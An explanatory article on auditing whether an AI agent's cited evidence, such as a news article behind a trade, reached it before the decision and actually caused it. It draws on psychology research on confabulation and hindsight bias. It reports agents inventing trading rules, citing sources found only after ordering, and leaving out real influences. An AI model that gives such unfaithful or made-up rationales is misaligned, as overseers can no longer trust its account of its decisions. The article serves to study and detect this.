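# Checking Whether an Agent's Cited Evidence Preceded and Drove Its Decision

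## What a cited reason claims, and how each claim can fail

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, for example by searching the web, calling software tools or placing orders on a market. Agents often cite a news article, a database record or a tool's output as the reason for an action. Anyone who wants to rely on such a citation has to check whether the evidence reached the agent before it decided, and whether the agent would have decided differently without it.

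In an invented case, a trading agent buys 200 shares in a manufacturer at 14:03:10. Its one-sentence reason is that the company's quarterly earnings beat analysts' forecasts, according to a news article it cites by headline and link. The news site published the article at 13:58:00, and the agent's search tool returned it at 14:02:41.

### From search result to order

Such an agent is an ordinary program wrapped around a language model. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes the basic cycle, in which the program writes current prices and news into a prompt, the model replies with trades, and the program sends them to a real or simulated broker. The model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next word, including the instructions, the state of the portfolio, retrieved articles and the results of earlier tool calls. Its only other source of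 information is what it learned in training, which carries no timestamp.

Some programs choose the evidence for the model. Wang's agents receive at most three headlines per stock from the previous 72 hours. Other programs, including the one in the example, let the model fetch evidence by writing a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search for the company's name. The program runs the search and adds the results to the context. Before acting, the model may also write out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then places the order through another tool call, which gives a stock, a direction and an amount.

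The rationale is the set of reasons the agent states for its decision. The agent may state them before it places the order, in the same tool call as the order, or minutes later when a user asks. The rationale may differ from the chain of thought. For example, the agent might weigh five considerations in its chain of thought and state only one in the rationale.

How much of this is preserved depends on the log. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete log from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency. Each time the program called the model, the model had to answer with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe. The log included the prompt, response, reasoning, tool call, portfolio and resulting transaction.

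### Support, availability and use

The citation at 14:03:10 contains three claims. The support claim is that the article reports earnings above forecasts and that this favours buying. The availability claim is that the article entered the agent's context before the agent decided. Publication at 13:58:00 was necessary for this but not enough. The use claim is causal, and holds that without the article the agent would have bought nothing or a different amount.

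A reader can check whether a cited article supports the decision by opening the link. Checking whether the article was available to the agent before it decided requires a timestamped record. Checking whether the agent used the article is harder, because it depends on what the agent would have decided without it, and that decision never took place.

The table varies the afternoon's events to show how the claims come apart.

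| What happened | Support | Availability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article reports the good earnings, arrives at 14:02:41 and tips the agent into buying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same article arrives at the same time, but the agent would have bought anyway because the price was rising | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent buys because the price is rising, then finds the article at 14:03:25 while writing up its reasons | Yes | No | No |
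| The article arrives at 14:02:41 and reports poor earnings; the agent misreads it and buys on the strength of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The article arrives at 14:02:41 but concerns another company with a similar name, and has no effect on the order | No | Yes | No |
| The article does not exist; the agent invents it after ordering | No | No | No |

Three yes-or-no claims allow eight combinations, but the table has only six because the other two would require an article to influence a decision made before the article was available to the agent. The news might have reached the agent another way, such as through a price jump as faster traders read the article, but then the agent used the price jump, not the article. So if the availability claim fails, the use claim fails too. Since times are much easier to check than causes, it makes sense to check them first.

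All three kinds of failure occur in real systems. In tests before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, in 57% of their decisions to sell, the agents cited trading rules they had made up, with names like "Rule A". The figure fell to 3% after the developers removed law-like wording from the prompt and told the model not to invent rules.

Availability can fail when records are matched carelessly. Many backtests, which replay past markets to see how an agent would have traded, match headlines to prices by calendar date. As Wang points out, a headline from 16:05 is then placed in the same row as the 16:00 closing price, so a trade at the close seems to be based on a headline that had not yet been published.

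To test whether agents used the news they cited, Wang compared agents that could read headlines with the same agents when the headlines were hidden. Among stocks they held that had just had bad news, the agents sold 31.4% with headlines and 31.2% without them, apparently because of information already in the prices. An agent with a bad headline in its context could therefore cite it accurately to explain a sale it would probably have made anyway. But these rates are averages, so headlines could have caused some sales and prevented others, and the interval around the paired difference runs from 1.7 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

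### Unused citations and uncited influences

A rationale can contain an unused citation, which is evidence the agent gives as a reason although it made no difference to the decision. It can also leave out something that did make a difference, called an uncited influence.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give an example of the unused citation. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from passages that a search engine has fetched for it. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, even though the Ledger article was still in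 its context. It had given that answer before the four words were added, so it almost certainly didn't need them. On one set of questions, citations moved in this way for 52 of 371 claims.

Uncited influences can be mundane. A later fleet of agents from the developers of DX Terminal Pro traded perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price with no expiry date. The agents saw a board listing the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded assets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they picked assets just inside the top three gainers 1.75 times as often as those just outside, although the two groups were statistically alike in their market state. A rationale that cites momentum but never mentions the board therefore probably omits something that influenced the choice. The comparison does not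 prove this, because it covers the agents' choices and not their rationales.

Memory from training could also drive a decision. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a stock's ticker and the dates of an earnings announcement. The model correctly predicted the direction of the stock's move for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent replaying an old market might therefore buy a stock partly because of such memories while citing an article. This is harder to test, because an evaluator can't delete a memory from the context to see whether the decision changes.

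The two errors need different tests. To look for an unused citation, an investigator removes the item the rationale names and runs the decision again. There are few items to try, because the agent supplied the list. To look for an uncited influence, the investigator changes something the rationale does not mention and sees whether the decision changes. The candidates include everything the agent might have drawn on, so this search has no natural end. Passing the first test is no evidence of passing the second, and one purchase can fail both if the cited article had no effect and the uncited board drove the decision.

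Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, came close to measuring uncited influence in a forecasting model by removing news articles from its prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this shifted the forecast probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the reasoning text changed no more than it did between ordinary repeat runs. Such a small change is only a rough sign that the reasoning had left the article out, since it could have named the article in passing.

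Counting how often agents mention something is a poor substitute for either test. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) used a second model to label trading agents' explanations and found that they referred to news more often than to past prices or current holdings, but this finding describes only the explanations. In DX Terminal Pro, the developers moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of reasoning traces that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. Fees may have begun to weigh more in the decisions too, since the developers also saw agents refuse to trade because of them, but a count of mentions cannot separate a change in the decisions from a change in the explanations. Wang's first study makes the same mistake when it infers, partly from the 29% of decisions that gave news as the reason, that agents used the news.

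### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches how the decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged language model researchers to distinguish the two. The terms were already in use, but many papers conflated them or measured one and called it the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

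They also argued that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people cannot see the model's reasoning and so can rate only how convincing an explanation is. On this view, an experienced trader who reads the 14:03:10 rationale and finds it sensible has learned only that it is plausible. The argument seems right for use, but it does not apply to support, because a competent reader of the article is the right person to judge that.

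Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the distinction to citations. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. These conditions closely match availability, support and use. The one adjustment is that an agent must have retrieved the document before it made the decision. Unlike a system that retrieves once and then answers, an agent that keeps searching can retrieve an article after it has placed the order.

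Wallat and colleagues describe some citations as right for the wrong reason. When asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that agrees. Its output is identical to that of a model that read the document first, so researchers rely on indirect measures. These can give conflicting results from one task or model to the next, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

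A good outcome doesn't show that the cited reason drove the decision, either. If the manufacturer's shares rise 4% by the close, the purchase was profitable, but the article may still have had nothing to do with it. Luck alone can change returns considerably. In Wang's benchmark, the returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted contrary reasoning into the reasoning of twelve open models to look for a link between accuracy and faithfulness. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, it found only a weak, statistically insignificant link.

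An agent using tools can also succeed by luck. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. It looks up one charge and refunds another of the same amount, which happens to be permitted. The outcome is correct, but the agent never established that the charge it refunded was a duplicate. A careful record shows this gap. However, the paper notes that even a complete record of what the agent could see and what it did does not establish what the model relied on internally.

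### Why trading, forecasting and tool use suit the check

An agent's cited reasons are easier to check in trading than in essay writing. Search tools record when the agent received an article and brokers record when it placed an order, so an auditor can compare the article's arrival at 14:02:41 with the order at 14:03:10. The decision is also small and definite, as it is when a forecaster gives a probability or a customer-service agent issues a refund. If a model writes an essay on monetary policy and lists its influences, it is hard to say when it decided anything, or what would count as deciding differently.

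The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that records of tool calls connect the chosen tool, its arguments, its output and any later step that used the output. Developers can also make agents cite evidence in a machine-readable form. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), each numbered claim includes the identifiers of its evidence, and each portfolio position refers back to claims. These identifiers make it faster to check whether the evidence supports the claim and was available when the agent made its decision. They do little to show whether the agent used the evidence, since a model can attach an identifier, as easily as a link, to a decision that the evidence didn't influence.

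The biggest advantage of investigating a model rather than a person is that investigators can often run the decision again. A human trader asked to decide again without the article would remember having read it, while a model given the same context minus the article has no memory of the first run. But the model may decide differently even when its context hasn't changed. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded market situations three times each at the same settings, without the option of staying out of the market. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. When models vary this much, a single rerun without the article that ends in no purchase provides almost no evidence that the article drove the original decision. Investigators need many runs with the article and many without it.

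## How well people report the reasons for their own decisions

Long before language models existed, psychologists compared people's stated reasons with the real causes of their decisions. They found that people sometimes cite factors that made no difference and overlook factors that did, usually in good faith. An invented reason can sound just like a true one. People can also be accurate, especially about things they were deliberately weighing.

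### Rationalization, lying, confabulation and hindsight bias

Post-hoc rationalization means giving reasons for a decision that one reached on other grounds, or before considering those reasons. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as the reverse of rational action, in which a person works out what to do from their beliefs and desires. A person who rationalizes acts first, then comes up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often adopts them.

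Suppose a human trader buys a share because a colleague has just bought it. Ten minutes later she reads an article saying the company's earnings were good, and she cites it when her manager asks why she bought the share. She is lying if she remembers copying her colleague, but if she believes the article persuaded her, she is confabulating, which means inventing a reason without realizing it. Either way she is rationalizing, because she decided on other grounds.

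Hindsight bias is a mistake about what one knew or expected earlier. The trader would show it if she wrongly said she had expected the good earnings all morning. She could make that mistake and still admit that she bought the share only because her colleague did.

An explanation given after a decision isn't always a rationalization. The trader may remember correctly why she bought. She may also say she copied her colleague but that the earnings make it a good purchase, which defends the decision without claiming that the earnings caused it.

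### Causes people miss and causes they imagine

Some of the clearest confabulations come from patients whose surgeons had treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, P.S. They showed a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

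Gazzaniga and LeDoux could tell that the patient's explanation for choosing the shovel was wrong, because the half of the brain that gave it had not seen the snow. The case shows how fluently a person can invent a reason, but not how often people with undivided brains do so.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, looked for errors in how people explain everyday choices. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

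In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. The researchers expected the pair to bring Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, seeing the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

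People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. An agent makes the same error when it cites evidence it did not use, whereas the stockings example corresponds to an agent failing to cite something that influenced it.

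To explain these errors, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked about their reasons judge which causes would plausibly produce such a decision, much as an outsider would, rather than remembering how they decided. The *Rabbit, Run* study supports this, because students who had not read the crib description predicted almost the same effect that its readers wrongly reported. On this account, people are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but only because their general beliefs about what causes such decisions happen to fit the case.

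Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and students might have said that a passage moved them because they thought the experimenter expected it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the data did not hold up when analyzed for such expectations, and that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively.

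Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for subjects to observe. The effect of the word pairs, for instance, is a difference between students who saw a pair and students who didn't, which no student could observe. Many of the students may also have been right about their reasons. If 10% would have given the expected word anyway, then about half of the 20% who gave it after seeing the pair would have done so without it. A student in that half who said she named Tide because her mother used it may have been telling the truth. Smith and Miller also criticised the statistical tests in several of the studies. When they reanalysed a study by Nisbett and a colleague, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes.

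The stocking study is open to a similar objection. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that people may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argued that someone who shops this way might prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. Position would then affect the choice only through the order of the comparisons, and the shopper would have no reason to mention it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have tested whether people know what causes their decision process, when they should have tested whether people know the process itself.

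The objection is a better defense of the shoppers' awareness of their own thinking than of their explanations. Position still influenced their choices, and anyone who said the chosen pair was of better quality was citing a difference that did not exist. Such an explanation still fails if the test is whether a stated reason accounts for a decision.

### Reasons for choices people never made

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had overlooked an influence, but seldom that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show that an individual's reason was false, using a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, and on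 some trials the participant had to explain the choice while looking at it. For three of the 15 pairs each participant saw, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

Of the 354 swaps in the analysis, participants noticed only 46 (13%) at the time. Including those they reported in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing a swap when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

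Participants who did not notice that the photographs had been swapped explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. In the researchers' illustration, a man who had picked a blonde woman says he chose her because she had dark hair, which cannot have been the reason for his choice. Other explanations fitted the face the participant had originally chosen. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations were too vague to assign to either face.

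Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap gave the false ones about the same scores for emotion, detail and certainty as explanations of genuine choices. The false explanations were also about as long and contained no more laughter. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports. A listener who relied on confidence or detail would therefore have found it almost impossible to tell the two kinds of explanation apart.

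Johansson and colleagues considered the more radical conclusion that people might also be confabulating when they explain choices they really did make. The photograph swaps can't establish this, because people who describe the wrong face may have forgotten the one they chose, and people holding the right photograph may remember why they chose it. The researchers also had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. In interviews afterwards, 84% of those who had missed every swap believed they would notice one.

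Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with guidance. However, the interviews may also have helped participants remember the faces, which would be enough for them to detect a swap.

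### Judgements that outlast their reasons

In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy challenged the reasons students gave for a moral judgement. They told the students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they cited a danger such as birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many gave up one reason after another but kept the judgement, and some eventually said they could not explain it. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions, which people then defend with reasoning.

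Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that people tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. A student who thought the relationship would eventually cause harm had a reason for condemning it, even if an insistent interviewer got her to set that reason aside. The original interviews show that people can keep a judgement after losing an argument about it. This could happen just as easily if their initial reasons were the real ones, so the interviews do not establish that the students' reasons came after their judgements.

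### Misremembering what one knew

Explanations can also go wrong because people misjudge what they knew when they decided. In *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of little-known events, including an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told how an event ended rated that ending as more probable than readers who were not told, even when the reported ending was false. When asked to answer as if they did not know the ending, those who had been told still overestimated how likely they would have thought it.

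Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant. A trader who explains a purchase after the price has risen may therefore sincerely overstate how much the favourable news influenced the decision. Learning from an outcome is sensible, but people go wrong when they assume they already knew the lesson at the time they decided.

Written forecasts can be compared directly with what people later remember predicting. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their estimates. In *I knew it would happen* (1975), they reported that most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had taken place.

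Working in finance doesn't seem to eliminate hindsight bias. Bruno Biais and Martin Weber, in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance* (2009), argued that the bias should lead investors to underestimate risk, because someone who thinks she expected every price movement is never surprised and so concludes that prices are less volatile than they are. In an experiment with 66 students, hindsight bias did lower estimates of volatility. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, those with more hindsight bias performed worse, though this is a correlation and the bias may not have caused the poor performance.

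### When people report accurately

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) is the best-known defence of people's reports about their own thinking. It uses a model of memory in which the information people are paying attention to during a task is in short-term memory, so they can say it aloud in a concurrent report. For a retrospective report, made after the task, they may have to retrieve the information from long-term memory, where it may be incomplete or may never have been stored. People then fill the gaps by inference, which can produce a sincere but false account.

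In Ericsson and Simon's model, people who think aloud only have to voice what is already in mind. When asked for a reason, during a task or afterwards, they may have to work out something they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon therefore expected reports made during a task to be reliable when people voiced their thoughts as they came, and less reliable when an experimenter asked for motives or generalisations.

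Ericsson and Simon argued that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from conditions in which their own model of verbal reports would predict errors. People could answer many of the questions from general knowledge, without remembering anything. Some questions asked how they would have behaved in a different situation, which they had no memory of because it hadn't happened. In most of the studies, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson had partly conceded this, since they said their results did not rule out accurate reports from people who were interrupted during a decision or trained to observe their own thinking.

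Some of the support for concurrent reports comes from card-sorting experiments in which participants stated a rule and then placed a card. Dulany and O'Connell analysed one such experiment and found that the placement matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Reports made soon after a task could also be accurate. In another experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, people's descriptions of how they had responded to earlier problems matched more than 90% of the sequences of trials.

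These results show that people can usually state a rule they are consciously following. They are weaker evidence on whether someone choosing a flat or a share can detect influences outside her attention. Ericsson and Simon also accepted that concurrent reports leave things out. People say less when a task is demanding, and they report little of what long practice has made automatic. Mentioning a consideration while thinking aloud is therefore fairly good evidence that the person had it in mind, but a consideration she doesn't mention may still have affected her.

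More recent experiments have measured how accurately people report the reasons for choices that involve several considerations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much each attribute had influenced them, allowing for shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute.

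The reported and estimated weights agreed closely. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relationship, the average participant's correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. When the researchers asked 147 people who worked in decision science to predict the correlation for the homes, the average guess was only 0.44.

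About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their overall method, meaning which shortcuts they had combined. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves the way an outsider would. They showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights. These observers were fairly accurate, but the people who had made the choices were more so, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The difference suggests that people have some information about their decisions that they don't get from watching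 their own behaviour. This information could come from memories of earlier choices rather than direct introspection, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against that explanation.

This doesn't overturn the stocking result. Participants saw every attribute in a table and were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. The experiment measured how well people know the weight they gave to things they were openly comparing, while the stocking study concerned an influence that nobody had treated as a consideration.

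Another set of experiments more closely resembled the stockings study. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making*, gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting number pulls an estimate towards it. Participants then said whether and how each bias had affected them. Their answers correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45. This is clear evidence of some awareness, but the reports accounted for only about 9% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the biases affected people. Some participants came close to perfect accuracy.

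Farber (2026) found less accurate reports than the housing studies did. In the study, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% gave their top ranking to the attribute that had most influenced their choices, barely more than the 11% expected from picking an attribute at random. Measurement error may explain part of the gap from the housing studies. Morris, Carlson and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to estimate each person's weights. With only 27, the estimates could easily be too poor to match even an accurate report.

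Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that accuracy varies so much because people often don't pay attention to their own mental processes. He proposes that they could report many of the processes they miss if they did. He compares this to a famous experiment in which people concentrating on another task failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene. His proposal would fit the improvement Petitmengin's interviews produced. Morris calls the existing evidence circumstantial, though, and expects attention to reveal the higher-level steps of a decision more readily than the detailed computations beneath them.

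### Whether rationalization can be useful

Cushman accepts that people invent reasons and asks why they would have evolved to do this and then believe the reasons they invent. He notes that people also act on instinct, habit and social norms, without weighing beliefs and desires. Evolution, experience or culture has shaped each of these, so the actions they produce often make good sense. A person who asks what beliefs would have justified such an action may therefore arrive at beliefs that are true and worth having.

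Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then explains its action by supposing that they are, it is wrong about why it pulled back, but its new belief is true and it can use that belief in later reasoning. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction.

Cushman also describes evidence that people adopt the preferences they invent. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people wrongly believed that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Afterwards, they liked the place they thought they had chosen more than they had before. This shows that an imagined choice can change a preference, but not that the change is beneficial. Cushman notes that if an action was a mistake, rationalizing it spreads the mistake. For example,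 someone who wants biscuits from the kitchen but walks into the living room gains nothing by deciding that the biscuits must be in the living room.

One critique of his theory, *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), argues that he goes too far in treating rationalization as mostly right on average, and that it is unlikely to help in many important areas. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. If so, its usefulness is not evidence that the beliefs are true. *Letting rationalizations out of the box* (Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, 2020) questions whether the mind contains separate beliefs and desires of the kind his theory needs, and argues that he neglects the part other people play in rationalization.

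Even if Cushman is right, an invented reason is no more accurate as an account of the original decision, because the benefit he describes comes later, when the person reasons from the new belief. Adopting that belief may also make the error harder to detect, because someone who now believes the article justified her purchase will sincerely cite it whenever she is asked.

### Controlling the real cause

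Researchers can call a stated reason false only if they have evidence about the real cause besides the person's own account. In most of these experiments, they control the cause themselves by arranging the stockings, removing the passage or swapping the photograph, and then compare what they did with the person's explanation. Researchers now use the same approach to test language models' reports about themselves.

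How much researchers learn about an individual depends on the study's design. When each person makes one decision, comparing groups shows how often a factor changed the outcome, but usually not whose decision it changed. With 100 decisions from the same person, researchers can estimate what she generally gave weight to, although any one of her choices may have been an exception. The photograph swap can show that a single stated reason is false when someone cites a feature that the face they chose did not have.

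The experimenter also has to control what the person takes into account. Haidt and his colleagues could write a story in which nobody was harmed, but they couldn't make their readers believe it. To learn what someone expected before an event, a researcher needs a forecast written down beforehand, because knowing the outcome may change what the person remembers expecting.

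## Was the evidence available before the decision?

An agent's program can record what text it sends to the model and when, so an auditor can check whether the evidence was available before the decision without asking the agent what it knew.

A cited passage was available if the program sent the model an input containing it before the decision. The condition applies to each passage rather than the whole source, because an agent may have read only part of an article.

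### Nine times and one condition

The table fills in the invented purchase of 200 shares at 14:03:10.

| What happens | Time | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The company announces its earnings | 13:55:00 | No public report of them existed before this |
| The news site publishes the article | 13:58:00 | No reader had the article before this |
| The search engine indexes it | 14:01:30 | The agent could not have found it by searching before this |
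| The search tool returns it | 14:02:41 | The program has the text, but the model may not |
| The program sends it to the model | 14:02:42 | This is the time of entry, *e* |
| The agent decides | Not recorded | This is *d*, which is no later than the order |
| The program sends the order | 14:03:10 | The agent had decided by now |
| The agent writes its rationale | 14:03:10 | Nothing about availability |
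| The site last edits the article | 14:20:00 | The page may now differ from what the model read |

A retrieved article may not reach the model in full, or at all, because the program may shorten long articles or pass on only the top few results. The article in the log below passes the check. Each "call" is one request to the model.

```
14:02:38  call 6 output   search: manufacturer earnings
14:02:41  search result   article A17, published 13:58:00
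14:02:42  call 7 input    includes A17, full text
14:03:10  call 7 output   buy 200 shares; reason: earnings (A17)
```

In the next log the agent buys first and finds the article afterwards.

```
14:02:41  price tool      share price up 2.1% in the past hour
14:02:42  call 7 input    includes price data, no article
14:03:10  call 7 output   buy 200 shares
14:03:21  call 8 output   search: manufacturer earnings
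14:03:25  search result   article A17, published 13:58:00
14:03:26  call 9 input    includes A17, full text
14:03:40  call 9 output   reason for purchase: earnings (A17)
```

An auditor who compared only the publication time (13:58:00) with the order time (14:03:10) would pass both purchases, but the entry times show that the second citation fails.

Evidence that reached the agent after it placed the order was not available for the decision. Evidence that arrived before the order may also have come too late, because the agent may have settled on the purchase earlier, perhaps before it searched. The first log establishes availability only if the agent decided during call 7.

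In a backtest, the agent runs today but has to decide as if on an earlier reference date. An article can therefore enter the context before the decision and still contain news from after the reference date, so the evidence must also have been public by that date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) defines τ(*c*) as the earliest time at which a claim *c* was public or could be derived from what was public. The claim leaks if τ(*c*) is later than the reference date.

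The order time in a backtest is also an assumption. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, point out that a strategy can look strong when it trades at the same closing price that produced its signal, and weaker when it trades at the next available price. They recommend that researchers state which price they simulated.

### Edited pages, wrong clocks and unopened links

Suppose the article at first reported only the company's earnings, and the site added the comparison with analysts' forecasts at 14:20 without changing the page's timestamp of 13:58:00. An auditor who opens the page at 15:00 will find the claim the agent made, although the agent could not have read it there. The auditor therefore needs the text that the program sent to the model.

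Financial databases have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so an agent replaying the market of 2000 might cite earnings that nobody had seen at the time.

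Clocks can also be out of sync. The article's recorded arrival is only 29 seconds before the order. If the search tool's clock runs 40 seconds slow, the article actually arrived at 14:03:21, after the purchase. The auditor can avoid relying on the clocks by checking the saved input to call 7. If it contains the article, the model had the article when it wrote the order.

Some agents begin each session with a summary of earlier ones. Suppose the agent read a long report on the manufacturer that morning and saved only the note "strong quarter". When it makes its decision that afternoon, it has the note but not the rest of the report. It can reasonably cite the report for the claim that the quarter was strong. If it also cites the report for an 8% rise in sales, the agent did not have that figure in its context when it decided, and may have looked it up later or made it up.

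An agent that receives only the headline "Manufacturer beats forecasts" has that claim available, but not the explanation in the article's sixth paragraph. Search results often consist of links with short snippets, so an agent that cites a page it never opened had at most the snippet. If the link never appeared in any input, the citation fails the check even if the page exists and supports the purchase. The agent may have relied on what the model retained about the page from training, which could be wrong or out of date.

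### Leaks through date-filtered search

Forecasting researchers often test models on questions that already have known answers, because waiting for new events can take months or years. They usually let the model search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the forecast. Look-ahead leakage occurs when later information reaches the model anyway.

Paleka and colleagues explain why date filters fail. Sites update pages without changing the publication date, current sidebars and comments appear beside old articles, and search engines may be unable to determine when a page first appeared. One of their searches, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

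Search rankings can leak information about later events even when the pages returned are old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, articles on US politics ranked highly, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Each article might pass an availability check, but it ranked highly partly because of what happened later. The researchers suggest simple word matching or older ranking models, though these may return worse results.

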